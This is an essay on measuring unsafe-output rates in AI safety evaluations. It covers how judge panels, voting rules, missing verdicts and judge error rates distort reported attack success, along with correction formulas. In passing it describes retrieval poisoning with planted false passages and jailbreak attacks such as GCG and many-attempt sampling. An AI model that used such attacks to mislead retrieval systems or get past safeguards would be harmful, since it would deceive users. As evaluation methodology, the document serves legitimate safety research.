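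"Partial" is a grade of severity, not an unknown, so the range from 2.6% to 29.1% doesn't measure uncertainty from unknown verdicts. The evaluator has to choose a standard, preferably before seeing the results. Niloy and Rahaman acknowledge that they chose to include "partial" after seeing their results.

They also call the headline rate provisional. Nobody has properly validated the judge, which was given only the first 500 characters of each response, and a first check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did.

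### Intervals that overlap

Worst-case intervals also show which comparisons survive the unknowns. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, studied systems that look up documents before answering a question. An attacker plants false passages among the documents to make the system give a chosen wrong answer. A language model then judged whether each response endorsed that answer, with "yes", "no" and "uncertain" as options. There were 100 questions in each test. The ranges below run from the share of "yes" verdicts to the combined share of "yes" and "uncertain":

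| Questions and planted passages | No defense | KeywordAgg | Caution prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | 35–44% | 34–47% | 61–71% | 11–21% |
| HotpotQA, five | 77–87% | 58–75% | 76–95% | 9–15% |
| Natural Questions, one | 42–53% | 20–33% | 55–68% | 7–18% |
| Natural Questions, five | 59–84% | 47–60% | 65–94% | 2–11% |

KeywordAgg compares answers from separate passages, TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages, and the caution prompt is only an instruction to the model to be careful with unreliable evidence. TrustRAG has the lowest range in every row, so it would rank first however the uncertain cases were settled. With one planted passage, the caution prompt does worse than no defense on both sets of questions.

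We can't tell from the first row whether KeywordAgg is better than no defense. If "uncertain" counts as "no", KeywordAgg is slightly better, at 34% against 35%. If the evaluator drops the uncertain cases, it is slightly worse, at 39.1% against 38.5%. If "uncertain" counts as "yes", it is worse by three points. A paper that gave only one comparison could report either order with correct arithmetic.

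One defense can be better than another even when their ranges overlap. With five planted passages on Natural Questions, the ranges for KeywordAgg and no defense overlap by a single point. KeywordAgg fails to beat no defense only if nearly all of its 13 uncertain cases are successful attacks and nearly none of the 25 uncertain cases without a defense are. That is possible but unlikely, and labeling a few of those cases would rule it out.

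Even when two ranges don't overlap, the difference between them may not be real, because the ranges don't account for sampling error or the judge's mistakes. With 100 questions, sampling error alone can move a rate of 35% by about nine points in either direction. People agreed with 64 of the judge's 69 definite verdicts on endorsement in a check that deliberately included many difficult cases. The two-point gap between TrustRAG and KeywordAgg in the third row is therefore less certain than the large gaps elsewhere.

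To compare two defenses, Dahal and Xiong kept only the questions on which both defenses had a definite verdict. In the third row this left 77 questions, on which TrustRAG's rate was 14.3 points below KeywordAgg's. Over all 100 questions, TrustRAG's rate could be from 2 to 26 points lower, depending on the unknown verdicts. TrustRAG's rate is lower throughout that range, but 14.3 points is a good estimate for all 100 questions only if the 23 excluded ones resemble the rest.

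The uncertain verdicts have a larger effect on another result. A defense is less useful if it also worsens answers to ordinary questions, so Dahal and Xiong tested 200 HotpotQA questions without planted passages. The judge was uncertain whether TrustRAG's answer was correct in 147 cases. TrustRAG's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 14.5% to 88%, compared with 43.5% to 83.5% for no defense. Dropping the uncertain cases would give 55% for TrustRAG and 73% for no defense, which would make the defense appear to clearly lower accuracy. Dahal and Xiong rightly say that whether it does is unresolved.

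### What evaluation software does by default

If an evaluator doesn't choose how to treat missing verdicts, the software's defaults apply. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has different defaults depending on why a verdict is missing. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four test items. The first answer is correct and the second is incorrect. The scoring program crashes on the third item and marks the fourth as unscored. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% because it leaves out both missing scores, and it records the crash and the unscored item separately.

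Other kinds of missing answer count as zero. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* says the standard text-matching scorers mark an empty response as incorrect. According to UK AISI's *custom scorers* guide, the default conversion turns "no answer" into 0 and "partial" into 0.5.

| What happens | Default in Inspect |
|---|---|
| The scoring program crashes | Left out |
| The scoring program marks the item as unscored | Left out and counted separately |
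| The tested model returns an empty response | 0 |
| The scoring program returns "no answer" | 0 |
| The scoring program returns "partial" | 0.5 |
| The scoring program returns a word that Inspect doesn't recognize | 0 |

A zero counts as safe if 1 means "the attack succeeded", but as unsafe if 1 means "the model behaved safely". Two teams using the same software and the same judge could therefore get errors in opposite directions.

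The last row of the table is the most dangerous. In the guide's example, the word "pass" becomes 0 unless the evaluator supplies a conversion. By the same rule, the verdicts "unsafe", "unknown" and "safe" would probably all become 0, and the report would show an unsafe rate of 0%.

Evaluators can override these defaults. According to UK AISI's *multiple scorers* guide, a score can have several named parts, and Inspect leaves out any part with a missing value and counts it as unscored. The "aggregate" function lets the evaluator count missing values as 0 instead. An evaluator who wants worst-case bounds can therefore store unknowns as missing values and calculate both ends of the interval from the counts.

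Commercial and open-source attack tools make similar choices. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Custom Prompt Sets Report* states that its attack success rate covers only attacks with a valid response, which excludes errors. PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming tool from Microsoft, has a separate "undetermined" outcome for attacks whose result it can't establish. DefectDojo, a program that collects security findings, imports PyRIT's results and keeps undetermined attacks separate from errors and refusals. It lists an undetermined attack as a low-severity finding that a person needs to read, but lists an error as information only, because the attack never finished and showed nothing about the target.

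Defaults can change between versions, so testing the software is safer than relying on its manual. An evaluator can enter four made-up results: two unsafe, one safe and one unknown. If the software reports an unsafe rate of 50%, it counts the unknown as safe. A rate of 62.5% means it counts the unknown as half unsafe, 67% means it leaves the unknown out, and 75% means it counts the unknown as unsafe. The evaluator should repeat the test for each way a verdict can go missing, such as a crash, a refusal or an unreadable answer, since the software may treat these differently.

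## Which rules under-report and which over-report unsafe behavior

The choice of rule can change the reported unsafe rate more than the treatment of unknowns does. The table gives the long-run rates that the example panel would report on a mild test, where 5% of outputs are unsafe, and a harsh test, where 50% are. In each pair of columns, the first treats the panel's final unknowns as safe and the second treats them as unsafe. "Majority" means the filled-in 2-of-3 vote.

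| Rule | True rate 5%, unknowns safe | True rate 5%, unknowns unsafe | True rate 50%, unknowns safe | True rate 50%, unknowns unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 18.4% | 30.7% | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| 2-of-3 majority | 4.6% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 50.0% |
| AND | 1.7% | 3.7% | 17.2% | 36.5% |
| Weighted vote | 5.1% | 5.1% | 44.2% | 44.2% |

The weighted vote uses Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that an output is harmful, and flags it if that chance is above 50%. It always gives a verdict, so the treatment of unknowns doesn't affect its results. Its cutoff assumes that 5% of outputs are harmful, so it flags too few on the harsh test, where 50% are. A cutoff set for a 50% base rate would report 50.0% there, but the evaluator would have to know the rate of harm before running the test to measure it.

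Averaging the probabilities instead of counting flags avoids this problem. Suppose the evaluator wrongly assumes that 5% of outputs on the harsh test are harmful. The outputs' average chance of harm is then 41.1%. Using 41.1% as the new assumption gives 49.1%, and further rounds approach 50%. Dawid and Skene's method uses the same loop but must also estimate the judges' error rates.

### The direction of the error

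As with a single judge, the direction of a rule's error depends on the base rate. Each rule has a break-even point, below which it over-reports and above which it under-reports:

| Rule | Unknowns count as | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged | Break-even base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | safe | 97.3% | 14.3% | 84% |
| OR | unsafe | 99.9% | 27.1% | 99.6% |
| Majority | safe | 78.4% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
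| Majority | unsafe | 97.2% | 2.8% | 50% |
| AND | safe | 34.3% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| AND | unsafe | 72.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Weighted vote | (none left) | 87.6% | 0.8% | 5.9% |

On nearly any realistic test, this panel over-reports unsafe behavior with OR and under-reports it with AND. With a majority vote, the direction depends on the test. If unknowns count as safe, the majority vote slightly over-reports when 2% of outputs are unsafe and under-reports by ten percentage points when half are.

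Worst-case intervals treat every definite verdict as correct, so they can miss the true rate. At a true rate of 5%, the intervals for OR and AND both miss it. A rule's interval contains the true rate only if that rate lies between the rule's two break-even points, which are 3.2% and 50% for the majority rule. At a true rate of 60%, the majority rule's interval would be 47.3% to 59.4%, which misses the true rate.

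Shared mistakes can change whether a rule under-reports or over-reports. The correct rate on the mild test is 5.0%. If the three judges were copies of one another, AND would report 8.3% instead of 1.7%. If they acted as copies on a random half of the outputs, AND would report the correct rate, but the panel would still fail to flag almost half of the unsafe outputs. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the rule alone whether a panel under-reports or over-reports, and needs to measure the errors of the panel as a whole.

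### Correcting for the panel's mistakes

With those measurements, the evaluator can work back to the true rate. Call the share of unsafe outputs that the panel reports as unsafe its detection rate, *D*, and the share of safe outputs that it reports as unsafe its false-alarm rate, *F*. Solving the earlier formula for the reported unsafe rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for a single judge, gives

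true rate = (reported rate − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

For the majority on the mild test, this is (0.0461 − 0.00725) / (0.784 − 0.00725) = 0.050 with unknowns counted as safe, and (0.0752 − 0.028) / (0.972 − 0.028) = 0.050 with unknowns counted as unsafe. Either treatment works if the reported rate, *D* and *F* all use the same one. An evaluator who counts unknowns as safe in the reported rate, but sets *D* to 97.2% because the panel calls only 2.8% of unsafe outputs safe, would get 4.0%. Dropping the unknowns throughout gives 4.2%, which is the true unsafe share of the decided outputs but not of the whole test.

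Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate *D* and *F* from a human-labeled calibration set and calculate a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both the test set and the calibration set. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The method also reduced bias for all six chatbots in a test on real user preferences, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

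The correction doesn't require the calibration set to have the same base rate as the test, only the same *D* and *F*. This is useful in safety testing, where evaluators may need to collect extra unsafe examples to measure *D* at all. An alternative, prediction-powered inference, adds the average gap between human and judge labels in the calibration set to the reported rate. On a calibration set that is half unsafe, the example majority gives 39.6%, a gap of 10.4 points. Adding this gap to the 4.6% from the mild test would give 15.0%, three times the true rate. This bias disappears if the calibration set is a random sample of the test.

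Human labels could also be used to estimate the unsafe rate directly, without any judge. Lee and colleagues compared this with using the same number of labels to correct a judge's rate. On the user preferences, none of their seven judges was accurate enough to make the corrected rate more precise than the estimate from human labels alone, though one was on an easier benchmark.

### Where the correction breaks down

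The formula needs *D* to be larger than *F*, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If the two are equal, the panel flags safe and unsafe outputs equally often and its verdicts contain no information. If they are close, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies every error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports near-chance accuracy of 53% or 57%, which implies a *D* − *F* of 0.06 or 0.14. A one-point error in the reported rate would then become 17 or 7 points after correction.

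Even with good judges, the correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 outputs with the example majority, counts unknowns as safe, and estimates *D* and *F* from 100 unsafe and 100 safe outputs. On the mild test, the correction raises the typical error from about 0.8 points to about 1.4, because the original bias was small and 100 safe outputs are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. About half the time, those 100 outputs would contain no false alarm, and the correction would then turn a reported 4.6% into 5.9%. On the harsh test, where the bias is large, the correction reduces the typical error from 10.5 points to 3.4.

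When unsafe outputs are rare, the uncertainty in *F* matters most, so most of the calibration labels should go to safe outputs. The best split here is about four safe outputs for each unsafe one. Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the split, based on a small pilot sample.

A low reported rate is also hard to correct, because it can be lower than the judge's false-alarm rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether items from different peer reviews were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, so its false-alarm rate was 3.2%. When the model's reported rate was below 3.2%, the correction formula gave a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero. In a safety test, a corrected rate of zero would mean only that false alarms could explain every flag.

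*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one set of cases, and the paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge is uninformative. This is right if the judge never detects one kind of failure, because no number of outputs would then reveal it. But it is too strong if the detection rate is known and applies to the outputs at hand. With a *D* of 20%, no flags in 1,000 outputs would put the true rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. The paper's correction, which turns a reported 10% into 29% to 56%, is only an illustration, because nobody had measured the judge's false alarms and the detection rate was for whole failure patterns, while the reported rate was for single conversation turns.

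### What "conservative" means

Whether a strict voting rule is conservative, as researchers often describe it, depends on what they want to claim. Requiring unanimity before calling an output unsafe makes it hard to exaggerate danger, but it also lets one lenient judge clear a harmful output. The rule is therefore cautious for claiming that a system is unsafe, but not for claiming that it is safe.

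The best argument for unanimity is that people can trust its flags. On the mild test, 99% of the outputs that the example panel flags under AND are unsafe, compared with 26% under OR. A developer who has to investigate every flag, or a researcher accusing a company's model of giving out weapon recipes, has good reason to prefer AND. But precision, the share of flags that are correct, doesn't measure how many unsafe outputs a rule misses, and under AND the example panel misses 66% of them.

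*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) compared a keyword rule, three language-model judges, and two votes among those judges on 1,440 hand-labeled model outputs. The keyword rule's precision was only 60%, partly because models that reason before answering often use words like "illegal" and then comply anyway. The single judges caught nearly all harmful outputs but also flagged many safe ones. A 3-of-3 vote's precision was almost 100%, higher than a 2-of-3 vote's, so Yang used it for every later experiment.

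Those experiments support two claims, and a strict rule is cautious for only the first. The first claim is that models are easier to attack when they reason first. With an attack called GCG, for example, the success rate on Qwen3-8B rose from 0.8% without reasoning to 9.2% with it. A strict rule counts an output as safe if any judge passes it, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the 9.2%. The second claim is that inserting a safety reminder into the model's reasoning, as a defense, reduces attack success almost to zero in larger models. For Qwen3-8B under GCG, the rate fell to 0.0%. Here the strict rule can make the defense look more effective than it is, because it misses any unsafe output that even one judge passes.

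Requiring a unanimous vote may have missed few harmful outputs in this case. If each judge misses 2% of them, a unanimous vote misses at most 6%, far fewer than on the example panel. But the judges' detection rates come from outputs without the defense. The inserted reminder often leads a model to write about checking for safety, and if such text makes even one judge more lenient, the 3-of-3 vote would record successful attacks as failures. Counting an output as harmful when any judge flags it would test the defense more strictly, and the claim would be much stronger if the rate stayed near zero under that rule.

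*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) uses "conservative" unanimity to mean the reverse of Yang's rule. Four judges voted on whether a medical answer was appropriate, and all four had to approve it, which is the OR rule applied to "unsafe" votes. In a sample of 50 answers, requiring only two approvals passed 16 that the stricter of the study's clinicians had rejected, while requiring all four roughly halved that number. The sample is small, and a single well-chosen judge did about as well.

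A judge's errors can also make a result conservative, whatever the voting rule. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) checked its main judge against two human raters on 97 items. The judge counted five safe outputs as successful attacks and never counted a successful attack as safe, so the paper calls all its defense results conservative. That is reasonable for the number of attacks that still succeed with the defense in place, but less certain for how much the defense helped. If most of the false alarms were on undefended outputs, the judge would have exaggerated the improvement.

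The industry benchmark *AILuminate* probably over-reports unsafe behavior, as its developers acknowledge. When choosing how to combine their judges, they gave priority to rarely calling an unsafe response safe and to getting repeatable results. They keep the exact rule secret so that nobody can use it to engineer a perfect score. They acknowledge that the evaluator has a high false-alarm rate as a result. This bias suits a buyer who wants to avoid a dangerous product, but a critic can't reliably cite the benchmark's unsafe rate as a minimum.

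Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by stating which claim a rule is cautious about and, where possible, also reporting the result under the least favorable rule. They can calculate both results from the individual verdicts, without any new judging.

### A committee that rejected an any-vote rule

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tests a patch that adjusts a fine-tuned model's weights to restore the original model's safety behavior. Three judges labeled the responses (Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B), and the paper compares several rules for combining their labels. One of the rejected rules, "optimistic any-vote", gives a response the desirable label if any judge does, so in the tests of harmful requests a single "refusal" vote makes the response safe. The paper describes this rule as an OR, which is correct for "safe", but for "unsafe" it is an AND.

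The table shows how many points the patch added to the average safety score, which is 100 minus the attack success rate. The column headings name the original models.

| Who decides the label | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | +8.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +5.6 |
| Any-vote for "safe" | +26.6 | +23.4 | +0.8 | +2.1 |
| Qwen judge alone | +12.1 | −3.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
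| Llama judge alone | −0.1 | +2.0 | −3.8 | +7.0 |
| Gemma judge alone | −0.1 | −22.0 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

Han and Takahashi chose the majority because any-vote greatly inflated their patch's gains on the two smaller groups of models. Rejecting any-vote was therefore the cautious choice for their claim. On the two larger groups, though, any-vote gives smaller gains than the majority.

The rows disagree too much for fixed error rates to explain. If a judge has the same *D* and *F* with and without the patch, and *D* is larger than *F*, it can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss. But for the Qwen3-1.7B group, the Gemma judge reports a loss of 22 points where the Llama judge reports a gain of 2. Either the patch changed some judges' error rates, or at least one judge is worse than chance on these responses. The single-judge rows leave out up to two models per group, which could explain small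 differences but probably not this one. The majority vote can have the same problem, so Han and Takahashi are right to treat the size of its gains as only a rough indication.

The agreement rates support the same conclusion. All three judges gave the same label on only 22.4% of the 275,966 responses. Qwen and Llama agreed on 53.5%, Llama and Gemma on 49.0%, and Qwen and Gemma on 36.2%. These rates also suggest that some verdicts were unusable. If there were only two possible labels, at least two judges would agree on every response, and the pairwise rates would add up to 144.8%. They add up to 138.7%, so all three labels differed on about 6% of the responses.

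The committee's "majority" is the most common label among the valid votes, with no minimum number of votes required. If only one judge gives a valid label, that label becomes the verdict, and the largest judge breaks ties. In an audit of 240 responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, almost every response received a verdict, but 35 had only one valid vote.

Unanimous labels weren't always reliable either. Another AI judge agreed with 90.5% of the unanimous verdicts in the HarmBench audit, but with only 11 of 28 in an audit of cybersecurity requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that agreement among safety judges doesn't reliably predict whether they are correct.

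### When equal bias cancels

If a judge has the same *D* and *F* for two models, its errors preserve the models' order but shrink the difference between their reported rates. The reported difference is (*D* − *F*) times the true difference. The common defense that an imperfect judge treats every model alike, so its errors don't affect comparisons, therefore holds only for the models' order.

When one system's unsafe rate is divided by another's, false alarms add about the same amount to both rates and pull the ratio towards 1. Misses reduce both rates by the same factor, which cancels out. Both effects apply to *AILuminate*, which grades most systems by dividing their unsafe rate by that of a reference system. A ratio of at most 0.5 is graded "Very Good", up to 1.5 "Good", up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" instead requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%.

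The next table applies these grades to the example panel, with a reference system that is truly unsafe 5% of the time and unknowns counted as safe:

| True unsafe rate | Correct grade | Ratio and grade under OR | Ratio and grade under AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 0.77, Good | 0.01, Excellent |
| 1% | Very Good | 0.82, Good | 0.21, Very Good |
| 20% | Poor | 1.68, Fair | 3.98, Poor |

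Under OR, a perfectly safe system gets the same grade as the reference, and a system four times as unsafe as the reference avoids the lowest grade. AND gives the correct grade each time, although it reports only about a third of the unsafe outputs. *AILuminate* argues that the reference system has the same bias, which substantially reduces its effect on the grades. But it chose an evaluator with few misses and many false alarms, and false alarms don't cancel in a ratio. The distortion depends on the evaluator's false-alarm rate, which is probably lower than the example panel's 14.3%. Even so, if the rate exceeds 0.1%, a perfectly safe system can't be expected to earn "Excellent".

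A judge's bias often differs between the systems being compared. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two systems that are both truly unsafe 50% of the time. The judge is right on 80% of each system's outputs, but it reports an unsafe rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if it detects 90% of the first system's unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about comparing two prompts and notes that epidemiologists have long known about the problem.

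When unsafe outputs are rare, differences in judges' false-alarm rates distort comparisons between systems the most. At a base rate of 5%, raising the false-alarm rate on a system's outputs by one percentage point raises its reported unsafe rate by 0.95 points, while the same increase in the detection rate raises it by only 0.05. A system that refuses in an unusual way can therefore look unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

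Attack methods can differ in the same way. Some add strings of nonsense characters to a prompt, and the confused answers that result may set off more false alarms. Attacks also differ in how many attempts they allow. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study's own attack generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the rival generated only one.

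If a request counts as broken when any of its responses gets an "unsafe" verdict, the verdicts are combined with OR across attempts, so false alarms accumulate, as they did for the Best-of-N attack. Suppose the example panel judges 392 responses to each request from a perfectly safe model. If the panel's errors were independent across responses, majority voting would report an attack success rate of 94%, and AND would report 5%. Errors on similar responses are unlikely to be independent, so the real figures would be lower, but a rule that works well for single responses can still be useless for attacks with hundreds of attempts.

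A judge can also seem to change its standards when only the cases have changed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) considers a judge that decides whether different versions of an AI agent have completed a task. If a newer version solves harder tasks, where success is harder to recognize, the judge detects a smaller share of successes overall, even though it treats each task the same way for every version. Similarly, in safety testing, if a newer model's remaining harmful answers were subtler, the judge would miss more of them, and the model would appear to have improved more than it had.

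Simulations with random errors don't rule out such effects. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly changed labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on how often its judge had disagreed with the reference labels, and the ranking of models barely changed. The paper notes that this shows robustness to random errors, not to systematic ones, such as a judge being more lenient with one model's style.

The correction formula solves the problem only if the evaluator measures *D* and *F* separately for each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested using one set of measurements for two models, with judges that marked answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's *D* − *F* was 0.38 for a Qwen model's answers but 0.09 for a Gemma model's, and a comparison with shared measurements confidently ranked the better model as worse. Fiedler's simulations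 also show that when the two models' values of *D* − *F* differ enough, a shared correction is less accurate than no correction.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each tested system and attack method. This requires more human labels, which offsets part of the saving from using an automated judge. Fiedler suggests that once an evaluator has checked that a judge's error rates are stable across a set of models, later comparisons of those models can share measurements.
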